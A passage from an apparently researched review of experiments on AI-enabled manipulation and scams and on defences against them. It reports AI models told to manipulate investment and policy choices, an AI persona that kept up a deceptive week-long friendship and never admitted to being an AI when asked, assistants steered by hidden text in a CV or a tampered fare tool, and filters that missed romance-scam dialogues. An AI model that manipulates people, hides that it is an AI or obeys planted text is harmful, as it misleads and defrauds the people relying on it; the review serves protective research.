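| Switched most of the $1,000 to the promoted fund, among those who had favoured the other | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Moved at least half of their remaining money into the promoted fund, among those who had not favoured the other | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Asked to discuss the strategy with a professional adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
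| Invested some of the real dollar | 62% | 60% | 52% |

The AI beat the cards, which were also slanted, by 25 to 32 percentage points with the hypothetical money but by only 8 to 10 points with the real dollar.

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. Among people who talked to the AI told to manipulate, 713 invested the dollar and 431 didn't, which gives odds of 1.65 to 1. Among those who read the cards, 531 invested and 489 didn't, which gives odds of 1.09 to 1. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.52 (interval 1.28 to 1.81). The share who invested was about 20% higher in the AI group (62% against 52%), not 52% higher, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than shares.

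The people who invested also probably hadn't made a mistake. Investing could gain them a dollar or lose them only 50 cents, so it paid on average if a large gain was more than half as likely as a large loss. The descriptions of the American and British funds made the bet look even better, because they suggested that the stable fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one. By those figures, someone who chose only that fund would double her dollar in a good year and keep it in a bad one. By contrast, the victim of a fake trading site can't win however the market moves.

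The AI's goal was to promote a fund, not to obtain the dollar. The measure counts investment in whatever mix the participant had chosen, so it includes people who rejected the AI's advice and invested in the other fund. The conversation may have made people more confident about investing. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking through the details may have engaged people more deeply than reading cards.

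The offer of a professional adviser, who would help participants apply the strategy to their real finances, was the only part of the task that concerned their own savings. The AI had no detectable effect on how many accepted. But accepting is an awkward measure of susceptibility, because a careful person would also consult a professional before investing. The teacher, for example, would probably have kept her money if she had taken Daniel's trading site to an adviser.

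### Policy, health and three countries

The AI had less influence on what participants did with their money in the other two domains. In the public policy experiments, 15% of participants in both AI conditions donated part of their bonus to an invented campaign group, compared with 12% of those who read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In the health experiments, 10% to 11% of those who talked to the AI gave up part of their bonus for a trial of an invented food supplement, compared with 10% of those who read the cards.

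The AI did increase willingness to sign a petition about the policy, from 34% with the cards to about 40%. The gain was smaller than in the petition experiments, I expect mainly because those compared the AI with an unrelated conversation.

The policy experiments also asked only about signing anonymously. The researchers forbade participants to leave the browser window, so that nobody could look up the invented groups. This removed one of the easiest ways to resist a fraud, which is to check whether an organisation exists.

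In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more willing than British and American ones to commit money or sign up for something, even though the conversations and cards strengthened their existing views less often. This comparison pools the experimental conditions, so it doesn't show that the AI had more influence over Indian participants. Still, the difference suggests that British or American results may not apply elsewhere.

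### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues also measured propensity, or how often the AI used manipulative tactics. They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and "othering" (blaming or disparaging outsiders). A second AI labelled every response in the public policy experiments. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses from the AI told to manipulate, and in 8.8% from the AI given only a hidden goal.

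The AI told to manipulate used these tactics more than three times as often, but it did not get detectably more people to sign, donate or change their views on policy. It did better on some opinion measures in other experiments. In the health experiments, for example, it got 55% of people to switch to the other supplement, compared with 41% for the AI with only a hidden goal. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy experiments, so they can't tell whether the tactics caused the difference.

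One explanation is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to change their views when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged outsiders or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No tactic was detectably related to what people did. These correlations don't establish cause, since the AI may have appealed to fear because someone was already resisting, just as it may flatter people who are already changing their minds.

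A smaller study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), points the same way. In it, 233 people discussed hypothetical purchases or emotional problems with an AI. In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time when the AI had a hidden goal, roughly twice as often as with a neutral AI. Also giving the AI a set of psychological tactics made no detectable difference. The tactics may have lost some of their effect by making people suspicious, since 29% of people who faced them mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% of those whose AI had only the hidden goal.

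Ordinary one-sided argument probably explains much of the AI's influence. Both versions of Google's AI could make a fund sound attractive by choosing which facts to mention, without needing to threaten anyone. Instructing the AI not to deceive people did little to reduce its influence in the finance experiments. In the conspiracy theory experiments, a similar instruction cut the AI's effect by about two-thirds, perhaps because it is hard to argue for a false theory without saying false things.

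Manipulation is also hard to count. The AI that labelled the responses was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult cases. On a small sample of those cases, after allowing for chance, experts barely agreed with the AI's labels and did not agree with ordinary people's at all. Such errors would make any real relation between tactics and success look weaker, though they are unlikely to have produced the whole gap between 30% and 9%.

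A developer therefore can't replace experiments on people with a count of manipulative phrases, and it can't rely on simulated conversations for that count. When an AI model played the participant, 64.5% of responses from the AI told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, as did 22.3% of responses from the AI with only a hidden goal. Both rates were more than double those with real people, which the researchers attribute to differences in how simulated and real participants behave.

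### How much a dollar can tell us

Losing half of a dollar that a researcher has just handed over is very different from losing one's savings. With so little at stake, participants may not bother to check claims, which could make them look more gullible than they are. They have also agreed to take part in a study and may reasonably trust its organisers not to cheat them. But small stakes could also make people look more resilient than they are, since no one in these experiments was in love with the AI or relying on the investment for something important.

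There is little evidence on how the size of the stakes affects the AI's influence. In the petition experiments, people whose bonus was £2 or £4 gave about 12p more after talking to the AI. This was roughly 4% of their bonus, close to the figure across all bonuses, so the AI's influence didn't disappear when the bonus was larger. But £4 is still a small sum, and it is easy to give a little of it away.

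A shopping experiment had less worrying results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, after secretly marking a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22% chose one, about what would be expected by chance. Among those who used a chatbot told to promote the sponsored books, 61% chose one. The researchers then offered everyone $1 for their book. Only 30% to 39% kept it, with no detectable difference between the groups. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money.

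The chatbot could evidently steer a choice that cost people nothing, but it did not make them value the book more than they would have valued one they had picked themselves. Salvi and colleagues emphasise that it didn't make them value the book less either, which suggests that they had come to want what the chatbot recommended. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. For fraud, the important result may be that most people gave up the book for a single dollar, since a scammer has to make people want something enough to part with thousands.

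Researchers can raise the stakes cheaply with a lottery. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would divide a £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. With about 420 people in the draw, the chance of winning was worth only about 23p to each, so the lottery raised the stakes less than the size of the prize suggests. People who discussed the decision with an AI found the advice much more convincing than those who discussed it with another person, but the two groups planned to give about the same amount (£26 after talking to the AI, £28 after talking to a person, and £30 with no advice). This is another case of people admiring advice without acting differently. It is weak evidence about persuasive agents, though, because the AI wasn't told to push for any particular amount and mostly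 endorsed what people already had in mind.

The experiments are probably most informative about frauds that involve small requests. Paying a $35 delivery fee for free furniture is at least comparable to risking a study bonus. Romance-baiting also begins with a modest sum. Asking for gradually larger commitments helped to collect signatures, so a small first payment may make larger ones easier to obtain, but none of these experiments followed people from a small payment to a large one.

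### What research ethics rule out

Akbulut and colleagues say that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they measured outcomes well short of the "significant harm" that the EU's AI Act refers to. They also showed everyone a debriefing video followed by a compulsory quiz. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the study, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the lab doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The company is exploring how to test higher-stakes conversations ethically, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs.

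These limits matter because companies use such results to decide whether a model is safe to release. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model's ability to manipulate people was below the level that would trigger an alert. The framework is meant to catch severe harm. Experiments in which the worst outcome is a slightly smaller bonus can compare models, but they can't show how close a model is to causing severe harm.

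Ethics also limit who takes part. Sabour and colleagues rightly excluded people whose physical or mental health might make the experience distressing, but this removed some of the people scammers would most want to target. Even among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to harmful financial options. The effect could be larger in the people left out, but an experiment that excludes them can't measure it.

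Giving participants more money to lose would help only up to a point. Giving $100 to each of 2,000 people would cost $200,000, and participants would still be risking money they had just been given. Letting them risk their own savings would be more realistic, but anyone the AI deceived would suffer a real loss unless the researchers secretly planned to return the money.

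## Mock scams tried on volunteers

A mock scam tests people in ordinary life. Researchers send a fake email to someone's own inbox, or have a fake official phone them at home, and record what they do. By contrast, people who divide an experimenter's dollar between two funds know that they are in an experiment.

### The consent problem

Warning people about a mock scam makes them unusually alert, so the results don't reflect their normal behaviour. For example, if residents of a retirement community know that researchers are testing how many of them would give a fake charity their card details, they will examine every email for weeks. Researchers could observe natural behaviour by saying nothing, but the residents would not have agreed to be deceived. Researchers have tried several compromises, each with its own bias.

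The kindest way to run a mock scam is to tell volunteers about it beforehand. The volunteers in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) knew that they would hear AI-generated and human voices in scam calls, and each clip ended before the caller asked for anything. A test like this can show whether a voice sounds real, but not whether people would do what the caller asked.

Researchers can also ask people what they would do. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, had 4,100 American adults listen to a recorded call or read a transcript, and 16.5% said they would or might do what the scammer asked. According to the team's own summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, it counted "unsure" as compliance, which inflates this figure. But stated intentions can also make people look too resilient. A woman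 at her desk may wrongly feel certain that she would hang up on a sobbing relative. *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, a study of a prize-letter scam, has the same weakness.

Role play comes closer to showing how people behave. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), participants played employees who answered the phone and held sensitive information about their company. They didn't know that the callers were AI or what the callers wanted. They may have talked more freely than they would about their own bank accounts, because the secrets weren't their own and their job was to help callers.

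The most common compromise is partial disclosure, in which researchers describe the format truthfully ("you will receive emails") but hide the purpose. They usually also keep the mock scam's request harmless and debrief participants afterwards by explaining the study's purpose. The description still puts some people on guard, which makes them less likely to comply. A harmless request biases the results the other way, because people agree more readily when little is at stake. Debriefing can also affect the results if participants then warn their neighbours.

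*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested people with mock scam calls they hadn't been told to expect, then debriefed them and asked for their consent. This avoids the wariness of volunteers who know they are being tested, but anyone who feels foolish can refuse consent, so the data may leave out people who fell for the scam.

### A government agency that did not exist

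*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a mock scam that began in October 2021 and targeted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 86. The scam used an invented agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. Its letters, emails and phone calls from a live agent told people about unusual activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits. The experiment used no AI, but it is a useful baseline because the participants didn't know they were being tested.

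Most participants (68.5%) never spoke to the agent. Another 15.1% spoke to it but were sceptical and gave no information. The remaining 16.4% engaged without scepticism or gave information. About 12% of all participants shared personal information, and nearly 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number.

The 16.4% is a share of everyone the researchers tried to contact. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, the figure is 52%. The lower figure is more relevant to a scammer with a list of phone numbers, but experiments whose volunteers have already agreed to talk measure something closer to the higher one. Both figures include people who only confirmed that they hadn't changed their account, which would not by itself cost anyone money. But a scammer who impersonated a real agency would probably do better.

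Participants who engaged without scepticism knew less about scams and finance than those who talked but resisted, though they were no lonelier. Loneliness may matter more in romance-baiting, where the scammer offers company, than in a call about a threat to someone's benefits.

This realism had serious drawbacks for the participants. They had consented to a long-running study of ageing, but an ethics board allowed Yu and colleagues to deceive them without asking for their consent to the deception. Of the 644 participants, 82 had dementia. The pandemic then disrupted the debriefing, which was still in progress when the paper appeared in September 2023, almost two years after the last call. Some participants may have spent that time worrying about a breach that never happened.

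### Emails to students and to retirees

In the experiment described in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues told participants only part of what it involved. According to the published version, they recruited people around universities and told them to expect "targeted marketing emails". Participants gave their affiliation and field, which helped an AI tool find them online and write to them about their own work. The links in fully AI-written emails were clicked by 54% of people, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails.

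People who have signed up for relevant emails have a good reason to open one, so 54% probably overstates the rate for emails from strangers. The ordinary scam emails were also much less personal, so the gap between 12% and 54% is due to tailoring and a better pretext as well as AI.

The tie between AI and human experts, whose emails also had a 54% click rate, is fragile too. By mistake, 11 of the 24 expert emails displayed their links differently. Eight of the 11 people who got those emails clicked (72%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The difference could be chance, but in groups this small, a formatting error could determine whether AI appears to match the experts or beat them.

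A test on older people produced a much lower rate. For Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, reporters worked with Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, to send AI-written emails to 108 unpaid volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a "behavioral study on emails". The reporters had chatbots write several dozen messages and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive.

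Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, give the counts: 12 of the 108 people clicked, or 11.1%. For a small number of clicks, the Wilson method gives a reliable 95% interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the share who clicked (0.111), *n* is the number of people (108) and *z* is 1.96. This gives (0.129 ± 0.062) ÷ 1.036, so the interval runs from 6.5% to 18.4%.

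The 11% is the rate per person, but each volunteer got between one and three emails. Across all 268 emails, the 12 clicks make a rate of 4.5%, with an interval of roughly 2.6% to 7.7%. For comparison, Reuters mentions that 5.8% of the test scam emails that companies sent to their own staff succeeded, according to the security firm Proofpoint. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, so it should be compared with the 4.5%, not the 11%. On that basis the AI emails succeeded no more often than workplace tests, although office workers and retirees may behave differently. The researchers sent no ordinary scam emails to the same volunteers, so the test can't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

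Choosing the nine best emails probably raised the click rate. Heiding and Lermen point out that recruiting people for a study of emails and then sending them several within a few days probably lowered it. Anyone who clicked also saw an explanation immediately, and could have told others in a community where people know one another.

### A click, a reply and a payment

Even with perfect samples, the rates from these experiments would not be comparable, because the researchers counted different things.

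| Experiment | What people knew beforehand | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, emails | They would get targeted marketing emails | Clicking a link in a personalised AI email | 54% |
| Heiding and Lermen | They were in a study of emails | Clicking a link in any of one to three unpersonalised emails | 11% |
| Yu and colleagues | Nothing about the experiment | Engaging without scepticism, or giving information | 16.4% |
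| Heiding and colleagues, calls | They were judging a call or a transcript | Saying they would or might comply | 16.5% |

The last two rates are almost identical by coincidence. One comes from people dealing with a caller they had reason to think was real, and the other from answers to a survey question.

A click shows that a message got someone's attention and didn't make them suspicious enough to ignore the link, but they might still have closed the page when it asked for a password. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor, clicked on a fake discount offer in the Reuters test. He didn't need a discount and couldn't explain why he clicked. The previous Christmas, he had entered his card details in a real scam to pay a false delivery fee, and his bank blocked the $200 charge. A click-rate study would count both events as the same failure.

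Click rates are a poor measure of losses because nobody knows how many clicks become payments. In their email study, Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate, so they used figures from legitimate marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. At those rates, a criminal who sent 10,000 emails and got clicks from 54% of recipients would have between 32 and 427 paying victims.

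A reply is useful to a scammer because it shows that someone is reachable and willing to talk, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the person believes the scam. Nearly half the people who spoke to the false government agent were sceptical and gave away no information. What people say matters more than whether they answer, and handing over even part of a Social Security number makes them less secure, even if they lose no money.

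A payment is the best evidence that a scam would work, because the person has acted on the false belief and given up money. None of these mock scams reached the point of payment.

### A week with two strangers

Romance-baiting takes weeks, whereas an email tests only a moment's attention. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed the scam workers, also tested whether an AI could build trust with a target. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer messaged two strangers on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers weren't told that one stranger was a person and the other an AI. Both followed a seven-day plan adapted from scammers' playbooks, without the romance.

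The AI partner ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o inside software that made it seem human. It paused before replying, made small typing errors, kept summaries of earlier days' conversations and went offline at night. When it forgot someone's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46% (ten people) installed it when the AI asked and 18% (four people) when the human asked. The 95% intervals are wide, at 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

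The result is suggestive at best. Every volunteer dealt with both partners, so the strength of the comparison depends on how many people complied with only one of them. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people complied with only the AI and nobody with only the human. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody complied with both, the split was ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

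The difference in trust is better established. Volunteers filled in standard questionnaires about each partner, and the AI scored higher overall, with a *p*-value of 0.007. If people trusted the two partners equally, a gap at least this large would appear in about 7 of every 1,000 such experiments. The AI's clearest advantage was in emotional trust, while its lead in perceived reliability could be due to chance.

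The study's design makes the compliance gap hard to interpret. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, with different pretexts, so some people may have preferred one app. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out, for reasons the researchers consider unrelated to the study. Real targets also lose interest, however, and counting all ten as refusals lowers the rates to 31% and 13%.

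The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who did this as part of their normal work. The AI was more attentive, and volunteers sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. The experiment shows that an AI can keep up a friendship for a week and win trust, which is most of what the labour argument depends on. It doesn't show that AI would outperform workers in a scam compound, who might have done better than the staff because they have months of practice and face punishment if they miss their quotas.

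It also leaves out the difficult beginning and end of a real scam. Volunteers had to talk to both strangers every day, whereas most people ignore a text from a wrong number. Installing an app that someone in a university study suggests is also much less risky than sending that person money. The researchers argue that their volunteers were probably more familiar with technology than typical victims, so the rates could be too low for more vulnerable people.

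Few volunteers seriously suspected the AI during the week. But when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which, compared with the 11 or so expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but choosing between two partners is also much easier than noticing, unprompted, that a friend isn't human. The volunteers had evidently picked up useful clues without concluding that the partner was an AI. Asking the AI directly would not have helped. The researchers gave three models the same persona and asked them 300 times in all whether they were AI, and none of the replies acknowledged it.

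The ethics board allowed the deception because the risk was no greater than in everyday online messaging and the question could not have been studied without deceiving volunteers. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, read the chats twice a day, and offered to delete people's data after the debriefing. They reported no harm, though one volunteer wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". A study lasting months would resemble romance-baiting more closely, but it would be harder to justify because volunteers would grow more attached.

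### What the content filters missed

A company whose AI can build this kind of trust might hope to detect when it is used for scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters on 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days. They used an AI model to write the dialogues, and experts on these scams reviewed a sample for realism. For comparison, they also ran the filters on tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats.

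| Dialogues (250 of each kind) | Flagged by Meta's Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by OpenAI's filter | Flagged by Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The researchers found that every flag on the romance-baiting dialogues was a mistake, including those counted in the 18.8%. For example, OpenAI's filter classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. The true detection rate was therefore zero for all three filters.

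OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language and missed every scam of every kind, so their results reveal little about romance-baiting in particular. Llama Guard 3's results are more useful because it caught most of the open scams. It missed romance-baiting because the dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. Until that point, a scammer's messages read much like those of a kind new friend, so a filter that flagged them would also flag real friendships.

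The researchers suggest looking for a pattern across the whole conversation, such as intimacy that grows quickly before the talk turns to money. Their dialogues didn't include that turn, so the test doesn't show whether this would work. Testing it properly would also require conversations from honest courtships, including some in which the couple discuss their savings.

### A relative's voice on the phone

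A scammer who clones a voice doesn't need to build trust, because the victim already trusts the person being imitated. In a survey by Heiding and colleagues, the most effective scam was a call in the cloned voice of a sister in trouble, and 36% of people would or might have complied. Routine calls about a credit card or an email account were much less effective. But the people surveyed weren't hearing their own sisters, so the study couldn't measure the effect of a familiar voice, which is what makes cloning dangerous.

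The survey does show that people are poor at telling AI voices from human ones. Respondents correctly identified AI callers about 70% of the time, but human callers only 24% to 46% of the time, depending on the recording. They tended to suspect that any caller was AI, much like the people who took human advisers for AI in text conversations. Respondents who often used AI were no better at spotting it.

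*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) tested familiar voices. The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends, cloned one person's voice in each pair, and used the clone to call the other person from a number they trusted. The researchers found that the calls were highly persuasive, especially those about family emergencies. The study was designed to explore people's reactions, not to measure a success rate. Even if all seven people called had complied, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would extend down to about 65%.

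Participants saw no quick defence except a family codeword that a scammer couldn't guess. A codeword could work even when the voice sounds right, but only if a frightened parent remembered to ask for it. The trial didn't test whether parents would.

### When the deceiver is your own assistant

An AI that a person chose to use can also mislead them if an outsider has tampered with something it reads or relies on. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, built a platform called HAT-Lab to test whether people notice. They asked 303 online volunteers to use an AI assistant for ordinary tasks, such as choosing the best job applicant or comparing taxi fares. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers had sabotaged the assistant in every one. In the hiring task, hidden text in one applicant's CV made the assistant favour that applicant. In the travel task, a tampered tool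 added $10 to a competitor's fare.

The volunteers consented to a study of AI assistants and learned of the sabotage only at the debriefing. After the tasks, the researchers asked the volunteers whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% said yes or were unsure, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but they also count 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack. Most likely, the 8.6% is a share of tasks, and the share of participants is higher because a person who did three tasks had three chances to notice something. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so comparisons between groups are only approximate.

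Stronger warnings helped somewhat. The share who noticed something rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the assistant produced something suspicious. The gain depended on how easy the problem was to check. When the assistant wrote a cover letter with "University" spelled the German way, "Universität", 6% noticed anything with the disclaimer and 40% did with the alert. The taxi fares took more effort to check, and the alert raised the figure only from 8% to 15%.

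Because every task contained an attack, these figures can't show whether the warnings improved discernment or only made people more suspicious. Testing that would have required some tasks with an honest assistant and some false alarms.

Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which technical professionals noticed less often than other people. With the basic disclaimer, 6.8% of the professionals noticed, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The volunteers were also hiring for an imaginary company and booking an imaginary trip. Someone choosing a real colleague might read the CVs herself, although people use an assistant for such work precisely to avoid reading everything.

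Volunteers who missed the attacks often trusted AI assistants more after the experiment than before, particularly if they had seen reminders or alerts. One who did not notice the sabotage said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety", because she took it as evidence that the system was protecting her.

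## Trials of training, warnings and detection tools

Some volunteers with sabotaged assistants trusted AI more after seeing a warning, so protections need testing as carefully as scams do. A convincing trial uses real people, compares them with a control group, records what they do as well as what they know, and checks again after a delay. It should also include honest approaches alongside scams, to measure whether people can tell them apart and not just how suspicious they are. The table compares five trials. All four that involved people had control groups.

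| Protection | Tested on | What the researchers recorded | Honest approaches included? | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial on how language models work | 274 adults | Pretend payments, hotel choices | Yes | Same session |
| Phishing lessons at work | 19,789 employees | Clicks on fake scam emails | No | Eighth month |
| Short lesson on investment fraud | 1,976 adults | Stated willingness to invest | Yes | Six months |
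| Letters to past victims of mail fraud | 2,253 households | Payments posted to real scammers | No | Four months |
| AI models that watch a chat | No people | The models' warnings | Yes | None |

### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play a language model in training. They guess the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and then pick whichever of two replies a scoring system rates higher. They also see how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

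Each participant then talked to a persuasive chatbot in one of three scenarios. The chatbot asked for donations to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause (a version of MakeMePay with a human target), or helped book a hotel while favouring certain "featured" hotels. Participants knew they wouldn't lose any real money.

| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial |
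|---|---|---|
| Charity | 76% (41 of 54) | 69% (36 of 52) |
| MakeMePay | 32% (11 of 34) | 26% (11 of 42) |
| Hotel | 60% (27 of 45) | 45% (21 of 47) |
| All three | 59% (79 of 133) | 48% (68 of 141) |

After the video, 79 people were persuaded and 54 were not (odds of 1.46 to 1), compared with 68 and 73 after the tutorial (0.93 to 1), an odds ratio of 0.64. Fan and colleagues adjusted for the scenario and for differences in people's backgrounds, which brought the ratio to 0.58 (interval 0.34 to 0.99, *p* = .045), or 42% lower odds of being persuaded after the tutorial. The unadjusted share of people persuaded was 59% after the video and 48% after the tutorial, a drop of 11 percentage points, or about a fifth.

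The evidence for any effect is weak. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, and the upper end of the adjusted interval is just below 1. The interval around the unadjusted odds ratio of 0.64 runs from about 0.39 to 1.03, so it includes 1.

The tutorial also reduced persuasion by the charity about as much as persuasion by the con artist (7 points against 6). If giving to the charity counts as accepting an honest request, *d*′ was 1.16 after the video and 1.14 after the tutorial, so people became more resistant but no better at telling honest requests from dishonest ones. The amounts are slightly more encouraging. Among those who paid, the average pretend gift to the charity was higher after the tutorial than after the video ($72 against $63), and the average payment to the con artist was lower ($43 against $61). But only 11 people in each group paid the con artist, so that difference could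 easily be chance.

It isn't clear why the tutorial worked, if it did. The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI, but those ratings didn't predict who would be persuaded. No one tested whether the effect lasted until the next day.

The trial offers a rare comparison between human and simulated targets. GPT-4o got money from 32% of people in the control group, whereas GPT-4.5 had earlier got money from 57% of simulated targets. Fan and colleagues conclude that simulations may exaggerate how easily people are fooled. However, GPT-4o is the older model, so part of the gap may come from it being less persuasive.

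### Fake scam emails at work

Many employers send their staff fake scam emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Every employee got one fake email a month for eight months. When they clicked, four randomly chosen groups saw different kinds of lesson, and a control group saw an error page that didn't mention scams.

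Averaged across the ten emails, about 14% of the control group and about 12% of the trained groups clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The odds ratio of 0.905 has a narrow interval (0.863 to 0.950), so the benefit is probably real, but it is small.

The choice of email made far more difference. A fake notice about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of staff, while a fake change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Without a control group, a company that sent the vacation email first and the password email later could see clicks fall by 29 percentage points and wrongly credit its training.

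Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. This puts an organisation at risk if an attacker needs only one password, and it means that someone who ignores a few fake emails may still click on a later one.

The lessons had little chance to work, because more than half of the visits to a lesson page ended within 10 seconds and staff completed only 24% of the lessons. Staff who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a suspicious link than those who were shown one but didn't finish it. This may be because conscientious people are more likely to both finish lessons and avoid suspicious links. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because finishing a static page brought no such benefit. But answering every question in a quiz takes more commitment than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the people who finished interactive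 lessons may have differed from those who finished static ones.

Employees also had to take a yearly security course, but how recently they had taken it had no detectable relation to how often they clicked.

Training may work mostly as a reminder. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three fake scam emails to 4,554 employees of one company over six weeks. A message that only warned of consequences for failing future tests reduced later clicks about as much as a lesson did. In interviews, even the most frequently fooled employees said the lessons taught them nothing new. If staff lack attention rather than knowledge, a better lesson won't help much, and the benefit of training will probably fade as people forget the reminder.

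Training can even backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which half the participants saw a training page whenever they fell for a fake email. In that half, 801 people fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half, who were never shown the page. One possible reason, according to Lain and colleagues, is that employees take the page for a company tool that has just protected them. The volunteer who felt safer because of an alert made a similar mistake.

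Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found something similar in the records of 19,341 university staff. Everyone who clicked on a fake email was then shown a lesson. Of those who clicked on one fake email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Because everyone who clicked saw a lesson, the study can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. Lessons that urged people to report suspicious emails, or that used an emotional appeal, largely removed the increase.

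The San Diego trial is the better guide to whether training backfires in general, because it was randomised and had a comparison group of people who clicked but got no training. It found a small benefit from training, but it counted only clicks on fake scams, so it can't show whether trained staff also deleted more genuine emails.

### Learning the tricks in advance

Prebunking, also called inoculation, means showing people manipulation techniques in advance, in the hope that they will recognise them later. Games about misinformation are one form of it. Maertens and colleagues tested one such game and found that players afterwards rejected more fake headlines but also more real ones.

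The same idea has worked better against investment fraud. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) gave a representative sample of American adults a three-minute video lesson, the same lesson as text, or no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and giving small gifts so that people feel obliged. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one from a real brokerage.

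| | No lesson | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to invest in the frauds | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Willingness to invest in the honest offer | 5.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

People slightly preferred the frauds to the honest offer without a lesson, but preferred the honest offer by about 1.5 points with one. The lesson clearly improved their ability to tell the two apart, though it also made them slightly warier of the honest offer.

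Six months later, the gain had disappeared among people who had seen the lesson only once. Burke and colleagues had sent the other half of the group a reminder after three months, in the format they hadn't yet seen. These people were still less willing than the control group to invest in the frauds, so the reminder worked for at least three months. They were no less willing to invest in the honest offers.

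The lesson was most helpful to people with more financial knowledge. The text alone may have harmed those with less, since six months later they thought losing money on the frauds was less likely than the control group did.

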